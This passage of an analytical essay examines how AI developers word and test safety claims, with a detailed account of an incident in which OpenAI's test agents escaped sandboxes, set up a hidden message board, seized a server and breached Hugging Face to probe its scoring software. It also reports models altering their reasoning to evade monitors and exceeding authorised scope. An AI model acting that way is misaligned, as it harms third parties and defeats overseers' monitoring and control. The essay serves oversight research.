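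Small errors in describing this effort can mislead readers. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows that the company corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one passage six days after the card's date. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a model with a larger budget can work on a problem for longer.

### Four claims from OpenAI and Anthropic

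The table applies the five points to the wording of four claims and to the developers' descriptions of the tests behind them. The first two claims concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its report on sabotage (harmful actions the model takes on its own) by Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the missing details may appear elsewhere in a card, but a reader of the claim wouldn't know where to look.

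| | Astra "meets our Critical threshold" | Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor | Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 | Opus 4.6's sabotage risk is "very low but not negligible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | attacks on well-protected computers | monitors miss what the model is doing | any risk that grows with capability | the model's actions contribute to a catastrophe |
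| Measurement | finding and exploiting software flaws | how often the model alters its reasoning on request | a comparison of two models | a long written argument |
| Effort | experts tried it on hardened software | testers told it to evade monitoring | has to be equal for both models | not in the wording |
| Threshold | many protected systems, no person guiding each step | not in the wording | Fable 5's level | not in the wording |
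| Result that would have changed the conclusion | no working attacks on such systems | a score close to its predecessor's | unclear, because of "overall" | unclear |

The two easiest claims to test are both admissions that a model has become more dangerous or harder to control. One reason is that a single working attack shows that a model can attack a protected system, but a hundred failures don't show that it can't. Outsiders should therefore expect reassuring claims to be harder to test, and shouldn't treat every vague one as a sign of bad faith. The Critical claim also partly serves OpenAI's interest, because saying that a model is too powerful to release without special protections makes the product sound impressive.

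The wording of Anthropic's sabotage claim is vague, but the report behind it gives an argument whose individual steps a critic can attack. The report also states its scope, which excludes harm that people cause intentionally. The claim would be easier to judge if Anthropic had defined "very low", for example as a range of probabilities, and had listed the findings that would have raised the rating a level.

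Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 ends with a "risk-benefit determination", and the benefits it discusses include those of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Weighing benefits is reasonable, but a company that values its own existence highly enough can accept almost any test result, so readers need to know how much risk those benefits could justify.

#### Safe by comparison

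Anthropic based its claim about Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions. It concluded that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic similarly concluded that the model was no more capable than its most capable model.

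This can save a lot of pointless testing. Comparing each model with the most capable one, rather than only with the last one, also avoids a series of small increases that could add up to a large one without anyone noticing. But if the assessment of Fable 5 was wrong, the assessment of Opus 5 may be wrong too, as with the Boeing battery reviews.

The word "overall" weakens the claim. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is ahead of Fable 5 on some evaluations. It could still be less capable overall, but the exceptions would matter if one of them measured a dangerous ability. He also thinks Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If so, a claim that "Opus 5 scored below Fable 5 on every cyber and biology test" would have been more reassuring and easier to check.

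A developer can't use this argument for a model that goes beyond its predecessors. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes that model as advancing the frontier. Cards like this one are the best place for outsiders to look for thresholds and tests that don't depend on an older model.

#### Moving the biological threshold

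A threshold is only useful if its meaning stays the same or the developer openly announces a change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects to how Anthropic changed its description of the danger from novel biological and chemical weapons. The description used to cover a model that could "significantly help threat actors" and now covers one that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. He points out that the new test is strictly harder to meet, and that Anthropic called the change a revision in its Responsible Scaling Policy but a clarification in the system card.

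Mowshowitz is right to object to the label "clarification", because a clarification would not change which models meet the threshold. He also doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle to making a new pathogen, so a model could be dangerous without being able to replace a top specialist.

The new wording is easier to test, though, because testers can compare a model's work with a specialist's, whereas "significantly help" is very vague. So Anthropic may have made the threshold more falsifiable but also less protective.

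In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mythos 5 might have crossed it under the threshold's old wording, depending on whether the help extended to novel weapons or only to known ones. A developer that changes a threshold could remove this doubt by assessing the next model or two against both versions.

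### A score that went from good to bad

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Developers read it, often using another AI model, to catch bad intentions early. This works only if the model doesn't disguise its reasoning, so OpenAI tests whether models can change their reasoning when told to. In one task, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

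OpenAI first put this measure in a system card with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The result was very favourable, with the model controlling its reasoning only 0.3% of the time at a length of 10,000 characters. OpenAI called the general finding encouraging for safety.

The result was much worse with Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the rates for reasoning that was 750 to 1,250 tokens long.

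| Model | Reasoning altered as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These three figures aren't comparable with the earlier 0.3%, because longer reasoning is harder for models to control. But compared with one another, they still show a steep decline in safety on a measure that OpenAI had chosen and publicised. In some simulated attacks that succeeded, Astra wrote no reasoning.

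In its safety overview for the launch, OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in monitorability, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. This is some of the best evidence in any recent card that a developer's reporting is substantive, because a company that only wanted to reassure people would have had a strong reason to drop the measure.

It is weaker evidence that the finding reduced risk. OpenAI released Astra and said it was looking into other methods, such as monitoring the model's internal activity. As with Astra's refusal rate, an outsider would want to know what score would have blocked the release.

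The bad result also makes some of the good ones harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on reading its reasoning, it could also have produced fewer because it was harder to monitor.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models would stay within an authorised task in simulated cybersecurity environments. Astra completed an attack on third-party software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when testers spelled out that anything not listed was out of scope. In OpenAI's own trap tests, by contrast, Astra never attacked the security systems around it. Both results can be accurate because the tests differed, so a claim that Astra "stays within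 its permissions" means little unless the developer names the test.

### What reviewers of these documents have found

The best-known scoring of developers' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its researchers wrote 100 indicators in 2023, scored 10 companies on public information and let the companies contest their scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, says that 14 companies submitted reports for the second. Companies created internal processes for the index and disclosed information they had not published before, so outside scoring can change what developers publish.

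That is an achievement, but the index mostly measures things other than whether safety claims can be proved wrong. A company could disclose everything about the data, labour and computing power behind a model and score well, yet still describe the model's safety in terms that nobody could test.

The reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is closer to what an outsider needs. It has 28 criteria in six categories for how developers should report chemical and biological tests, along with examples intended as models. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it because reports often didn't contain enough information for third parties to vouch for the quality of the tests.

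*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 against the STREAM standard. Developers had written all three before the standard existed, so any gaps show what they left out when they had no checklist to follow. Three reports are also too few to describe an industry. Repeating the comparison on the same developers' 2026 cards would be much more informative, because it would show which developers improved once they had the standard.

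Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) puts developers' reported tests side by side, and they vary widely in detail. One entry on cyberattacks describes eight challenges covering four skills, including reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and lists the tools the model could use. A reader could ask whether those were the right tools. Another entry describes the method only as "threat modeling exercises and capability-based challenge construction", which is so vague that it is hard to ask anything useful about it beyond what it means.

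*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, by Samadi, is one of a few studies of how developers present evaluation results as safety claims. Samadi examined eight release documents and governance frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that the evidence that matters most to a decision often stays inside the company. Eight documents allow a close reading but can't show how common the problem is, and outsiders can't measure how much a company has withheld.

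For each of five types of safety claim, the NeurIPS position paper lists the material a reader would need to evaluate the claim and what developers typically leave out. It proposes that a leading machine-learning conference require that material. The rule could improve academic papers, but it would miss many of the most important claims because developers don't submit their system cards to a conference before releasing a model.

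*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing language models, recommends something simpler, an "assurance record" that lists who did the evaluation, what access they had, how they managed conflicts of interest and what outsiders can inspect. The survey also warns against merging everything into one safety score, because readers then can't see why a model got its score.

### Missing and late cards

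In 2025 outsiders sometimes had no card to examine. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March, but Fortune (2025) found in April that it had no model card. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a card later that month, but customers had already been using the model for weeks, so the card couldn't have informed their decision to start.

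OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That might have been true, and a full card for every minor release could easily become clutter. But the developer decides which models count as minor. A short notice comparing GPT-4.1 with an earlier model, similar to Anthropic's claim about Opus 5, would have let people check that decision.

The timing of system cards now looks better, at least among the leading developers. The safety overview in Astra's card opens with "Today, we are releasing" (OpenAI, 2026), which suggests that the card came out with the model. OpenAI has also kept the card up to date. On 22 September it noted that it had changed some of the alignment evaluations and added results from the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. This was a sensible addition,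 because such agents can fail in ways that a chatbot can't.

When OpenAI revises a card after release, a reader in October can't easily tell what it knew in September. The dated changelog mostly solves this. It would solve it completely if developers always kept the original results beside the new ones, since they relied on the original results when they approved the release.

System cards have also grown longer. The Claude Opus 4.5 card from November 2025 had 150 pages, according to *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025). The Opus 4.7 card, published five months later, had 232 pages, about 55% more, according to the kingjinsight blog. The same blog says the card covers nine areas of risk and capability, each with its own methods, and includes outside checks and transcripts of failures.

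Some of that extra length is useful, but length alone doesn't show that a safety process is substantive. A construction crew can have a 90-page method statement without working more safely. Few people outside a developer have time to read 232 pages, so an outsider with an hour would do better to find the five or six conclusions on which the release depended and look for the five points in each.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups its tests under malicious use and loss of control, with separate checks of dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and manipulation. xAI says it gives the method and result for each risk, but this may not include a threshold or what would have changed the conclusion.

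Google published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro performed under its safety framework. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main routes Google has identified. These thresholds are a good basis for falsifiable claims. A critic could refute a claim that a model is below a level by showing that it has those abilities, or refute the threshold itself by showing that a model can cause the harm without one of them.

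### Reasons developers give for saying less

Some details would help an attacker or a competitor. A biology test may contain steps that a developer wants to keep out of circulation, and published questions can leak into the training of later models. These are reasons to withhold the questions, but not the passing mark, the number of attempts or the name of the organisation that ran the test, none of which would help anyone make a pathogen. Developers already share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, so they could state in the card which institute has seen the full results and whether it agreed with the conclusion.

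Another reply is that judgement can't be reduced to a set of thresholds, and there is good evidence for this. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model plays an airline agent and is supposed to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. Opus 4.5 found that it could legitimately help by upgrading the cabin and then changing the flights. Anyone going by the score alone would have counted this good work as a mistake, and a dangerous model could just as easily pass a badly designed test. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise found no evidence that one threshold would suit every model.

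Judgements can still be open to refutation. A developer can set a threshold in advance and explain any departure from it, or break a broad judgement into narrower claims. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz describes, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, assess four claims about whether its models could covertly work against their developers. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single clear case in OpenAI's records would refute that claim, but not a claim of "very low risk".

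The hardest objection to answer is that a company may choose precise claims because they are easy to meet. It could promise that no model will score above 90% on a test where current models get 30%, or pick the threshold after seeing the result. Such a claim has all five points but is almost useless. Outsiders can partly guard against this by checking when the company set the threshold, whether any models came close to it, and whether any model has failed the test, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

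Precision can also draw attention away from what the developer didn't measure. In its June card, Anthropic reported that the new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changing the model's instructions in its own app had largely fixed this. A card organised entirely around capability thresholds might have left this out. The best cards will probably always combine a few precise claims with a less precise account of what went wrong.

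### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements it had kept private for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually guard such data as trade secrets.

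The measure is log-perplexity, which is an average over the *N* tokens of a test text:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token | the text before it)

A lower figure means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a figure of *L* means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−*L*) on average (geometric mean).

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
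|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The figures could have been unfavourable to OpenAI, and some are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pachocki accepts that publishing gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. The recent figures also strengthen the case for tighter limits on the company, because they show its models improving unusually fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was glad to see the figures and hoped that other developers would publish theirs.

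However, OpenAI chose to publish the series after a large improvement, and a company that raises money on its technical lead benefits from showing such progress. Publishing the same graph in 2025, when the line was nearly flat, would have been more impressive. The disclosure will be better evidence of openness if OpenAI keeps updating the graph through the next flat stretch.

Outsiders also can't reproduce the numbers, because the test text is a held-out part of OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz reports that some people worry the figures don't correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI could settle the matter by letting an evaluator rerun the old models on the same text.

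The post also shows how hard it is to test claims about AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic's cards cover automated AI research as well, and a developer might conclude, for example, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. Although that claim includes a number, a critic would need an agreed measure of progress, a length of time that counts as sustained, and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computers and staff to prove it wrong. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in smaller part" to automation. His graph shows the improvement, but he gives no figures for how much each contributed.

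Perplexity doesn't measure safety. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki concedes the second point. He also concedes that perplexity misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their scores.

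He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. But he set no first limit, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, the figures are a valuable disclosure but don't commit OpenAI to anything. OpenAI could change that without waiting for its rivals. It could name its own limit, say 0.70, state what monitoring it would need before training a model past it, and publish the next score whether or not the model stayed within the limit.

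## The Hugging Face incident: written safeguards and working safeguards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, an unplanned test of OpenAI's claims about its internal safeguards. OpenAI later published an account, with dates, of what its staff had known. Outsiders rarely get such an account, and this one lets them compare the safeguards OpenAI had described with the ones that were running.

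The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two months of warnings

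The timeline comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, but others found notes there and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from environments that OpenAI thought were closed. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

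On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.

The agents' activity crashed the package server late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

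The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff connected the attack to their own agents on 20 July, after a new security alert, and the company announced this on 21 July.

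OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. But one team had seen an agent using it in late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. At least some staff therefore knew about the message board before the crash, and the information didn't reach those leaders. It is still unknown whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors.

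### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

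This is good evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but it is almost no evidence of how OpenAI's staff behaved. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's account of the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, though that account is easier to believe because both embarrass the company.

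METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it. METR also didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and said this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

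METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, because they wrongly believed it would check their method as well as their answers. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, so keeping the answers somewhere safer probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. This corrects a common belief that the agents wanted to steal an answer key. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote as much in a letter to Altman on 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026).

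METR has since asked for much deeper access in future cases. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, search training data for earlier examples and interview staff. Interviews would help most in finding out why nobody stopped the tests in June.

### Monitors that ran somewhere else

Not For Private Gain points out that, before the incident, OpenAI had spoken publicly about the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally. By OpenAI's own account, its chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but it admitted that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

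The earlier statements could have been accurate, because OpenAI didn't promise in them to monitor every test. But outsiders who heard that OpenAI monitored its internal systems would naturally have assumed that this included agents it had asked to attack software.

A single coverage figure can hide such a gap. Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding sessions and 500 hacking tests a day. If it monitors 90% of the coding sessions and none of the tests, it can truthfully say that it monitors about 86% of its agents. The unmonitored 14% includes every hacking test, where an agent is most likely to attack something. A useful disclosure would give coverage separately for training, testing and everyday use.

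OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking requests would prevent a hacking test from measuring anything. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, because such a monitor wouldn't change the score. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on coding rather than research, so the most likely explanation is that nobody had extended it to these tests.

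OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it already knew about the incident, and a detector should do well on a case its designers have studied. An alert also achieves nothing if staff let the activity continue, as they did on 27 June. The 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which OpenAI introduced in August, may matter more than the better monitors because someone must now justify continuing the activity, whereas in June someone had to justify stopping it.

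The new policy requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In the technical report, published the same day, OpenAI said it was still working towards monitoring all tool-using work. Full coverage may also catch less than it once would have, because Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Which safeguards failed, and how

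The table separates safeguards that OpenAI didn't have from those it had but didn't use, and those it used without success.

| Step | Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May: agents exchange messages | separation between agents | used, ineffective |
| Late May: a team notices | rule for reporting such behaviour | missing or unclear |
| 27 June: unusual network activity | security alert | used, worked |
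| 27 June: the test continues | rule on when to stop a test | missing or unclear |
| 5–6 July: repair of the server | incident response | used, partly effective |
| 7 July: tests resume | rule on who approves a restart | missing or unclear |
| 8–13 July: escape and attack | sandbox and network controls | used, ineffective |
| 8–13 July: escape and attack | chain-of-thought monitors | present, not used |
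| 11–20 July: recognition | security alerts | used, too late |

The entries marked "missing or unclear" are inferences from the repairs. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so some version of these rules may have existed without staff applying it. Outsiders can't tell whether the rules were missing or staff weren't applying them, and writing a rule fixes only the first problem.

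The Preparedness Framework was little help. It requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but staff have to run hacking tests to find out whether a model is Critical. They therefore have to base the safeguards for those tests on a forecast of what the model might do. In August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

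### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The advice of 27 June is easier to defend than it looks. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so suspicious activity from it wouldn't surprise a responder. Outsiders also don't know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Each alert seems like an obvious warning when the list includes only those that came before a disaster.

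The restart is harder to excuse because by 7 July responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared server. That was reason enough to ask for extra monitoring before running the same kind of test again, even if nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. However, OpenAI's staff seem to have treated this as a software problem, and fixing a flaw and resuming is normal practice with faulty software.

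One failure doesn't show a safety process is empty. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Its security alerts led responders to the right test in June, and it reported the first serious flaw to the server software's maker the day after responders found the compromise. An empty process would probably have produced none of this. The incident is much stronger evidence about specific parts of the process, such as how information reached managers.

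#### Credit for disclosure

OpenAI deserves only a little credit for admitting that its agents were responsible, because it could not easily have stayed silent for long. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation.

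Outsiders would probably not have learned about the advice of 27 June or the missing monitors if OpenAI had published a shorter report. The company also corrected its account as it learned more, for example by adding that agents had used four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes aren't a failure of public reporting as long as companies date and announce them.

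Counting a developer's disclosed incidents could therefore mislead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and alleged that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. A company that starts monitoring properly will find more incidents, and Alyeska may have recorded fewer oil spills because nobody had time to report them. Eighty incidents are alarming if each was serious, so the severity of each and the time staff took to stop it would be more informative than the total.

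#### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, in which models reached real organisations' systems during tests (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

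Not For Private Gain says these companies had accidentally left models outside a sandbox, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of one. It describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious. That seems right about the harm, but the other companies made a more basic mistake. Someone could have caught it by checking the network settings before the test, without knowing about new software flaws.

Anthropic announced its incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which may have prompted it to go back through old tests. If so, the disclosure helped uncover problems at a competitor, which is a good reason not to assume that only the companies that report incidents have them. A developer that has reported none may have better sandboxes or may not have checked its past tests for incidents.

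### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

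About six weeks later, the aspiration seemed to have become a requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires every research job involving AI agents to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI may have built the system quickly, or it may now use "safety case" to mean something less demanding. Publishing one ordinary approved case would help outsiders tell which.

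*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deploying a system in a given context, but a model in training keeps changing. OpenAI found that in one of the runs behind its research model, the model probed forbidden infrastructure more and more as training went on. A safety argument that was sound at the start of that run might have been wrong by the end. A useful safety case would specify what change in behaviour would cancel its approval.

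Even a short safety case could have helped in July. It would have had to explain how staff would notice if agents left their sandbox, and a reviewer who asked for the evidence would have learned that the monitors weren't running. But the reviewer might not have asked. The Nimrod's safety case listed the critical fire hazard, but nobody properly assessed it.

#### How the new process could become clutter

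All three mechanisms that Rae and his colleagues identified could affect OpenAI's new process. A model may now need safety cases, reviews between stages, a Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report and a system card. This duplication could be useful if different people examined different evidence. If the documents all copied the same test results, the later ones would add work and confidence without making anyone safer.

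Generalisation is probably the bigger danger. A job where an agent tidies a dataset doesn't need the same argument as a hacking test. If both need an approved case, busy researchers will be tempted to write one generic case and use it for hundreds of jobs. The records would then show complete compliance, as the mine's risk cards did.

Over-specification would take longer to develop. After July, a sensible reviewer would add a question about package servers, and after September, when a research model got out through a configuration error, another about network settings. Each question is reasonable, but together they cover only incidents that have already happened. OpenAI says future incidents may not resemble this one.

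### Reviews between stages and Control Room

OpenAI described two stage reviews on 18 November. The one before internal use comes at a sensible point, because a reviewer can still prevent harm by withholding access. Once a model is in internal use, staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes.

However, neither review would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model behind most of it was still in the research stage. The relevant changes are those that apply during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. If that had worked in May, nobody would have had to decide whether the access was serious.

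OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November, is the most concrete addition. According to Raj, every research job needs an ID from Control Room, and the software that runs the models checks that the job still has permission to run. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. This is physical safety work in Rae and Provan's sense, and it resembles the release lock that the Deployment Safety Board seems to have lacked.

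A central record of jobs would also have helped with the clean-up. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

OpenAI says that Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is fast, but the main problem on 19 July was the delay before responders began stopping the tests. The security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. If staff had followed the new 30-minute rule, they would have paused the activity by about 12:35, before this happened. But they would have needed to know which job to stop, and that took time to work out.

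### Evidence that the additions work

The best evidence so far is OpenAI's 11-day halt in September, because similar signs in May and June had not led to one. However, regulators and reporters were watching closely by then. A halt that the company disclosed only later would be more convincing if it had happened when scrutiny was lower, over an incident no outsider knew about.

False alarms will affect whether the 30-minute rule lasts. METR says the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose one agent in a batch of 20,000 is breaking out, and the monitors always catch a real escape.

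| Harmless agents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Staff time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 20 | about 5% | 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | about 200 | about 0.5% | 100 hours |

In the second case, staff would soon assume that alarms were false and treat the rule as paperwork. OpenAI could publish the share of severe alerts that turned out to be real and how often staff missed the 30-minute limit.

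It would help outsiders to know how many safety cases the reviewers sent back or refused, and what the researchers changed as a result. It would also be encouraging if OpenAI stopped requiring safety cases for harmless jobs and explained why.

Some outside checks have started. METR is due to assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test four claims, including that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That claim could plausibly fail given Astra's results, so it is a good one to test.

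The most direct test would be an unannounced drill. An evaluator could plant a harmless imitation of an escape among thousands of real jobs at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. The evaluator should measure the whole time from the agent's first forbidden action until someone stops it, because in May and June the longest delays came after staff had noticed.

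## The AI Safety Index and other outside ratings

Many outsiders rely on ratings, in which someone else has read the documents and graded each company. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could plant a fake escape in its systems, and few people have time to read a 232-page system card. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns for AI regulation.

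### How the institute made the index

The institute chose nine companies in April 2026 based on a public leaderboard of model quality, continued investment in frontier models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company. Its staff then collected public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

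Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits received about 85 pages of evidence. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
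|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | D- |

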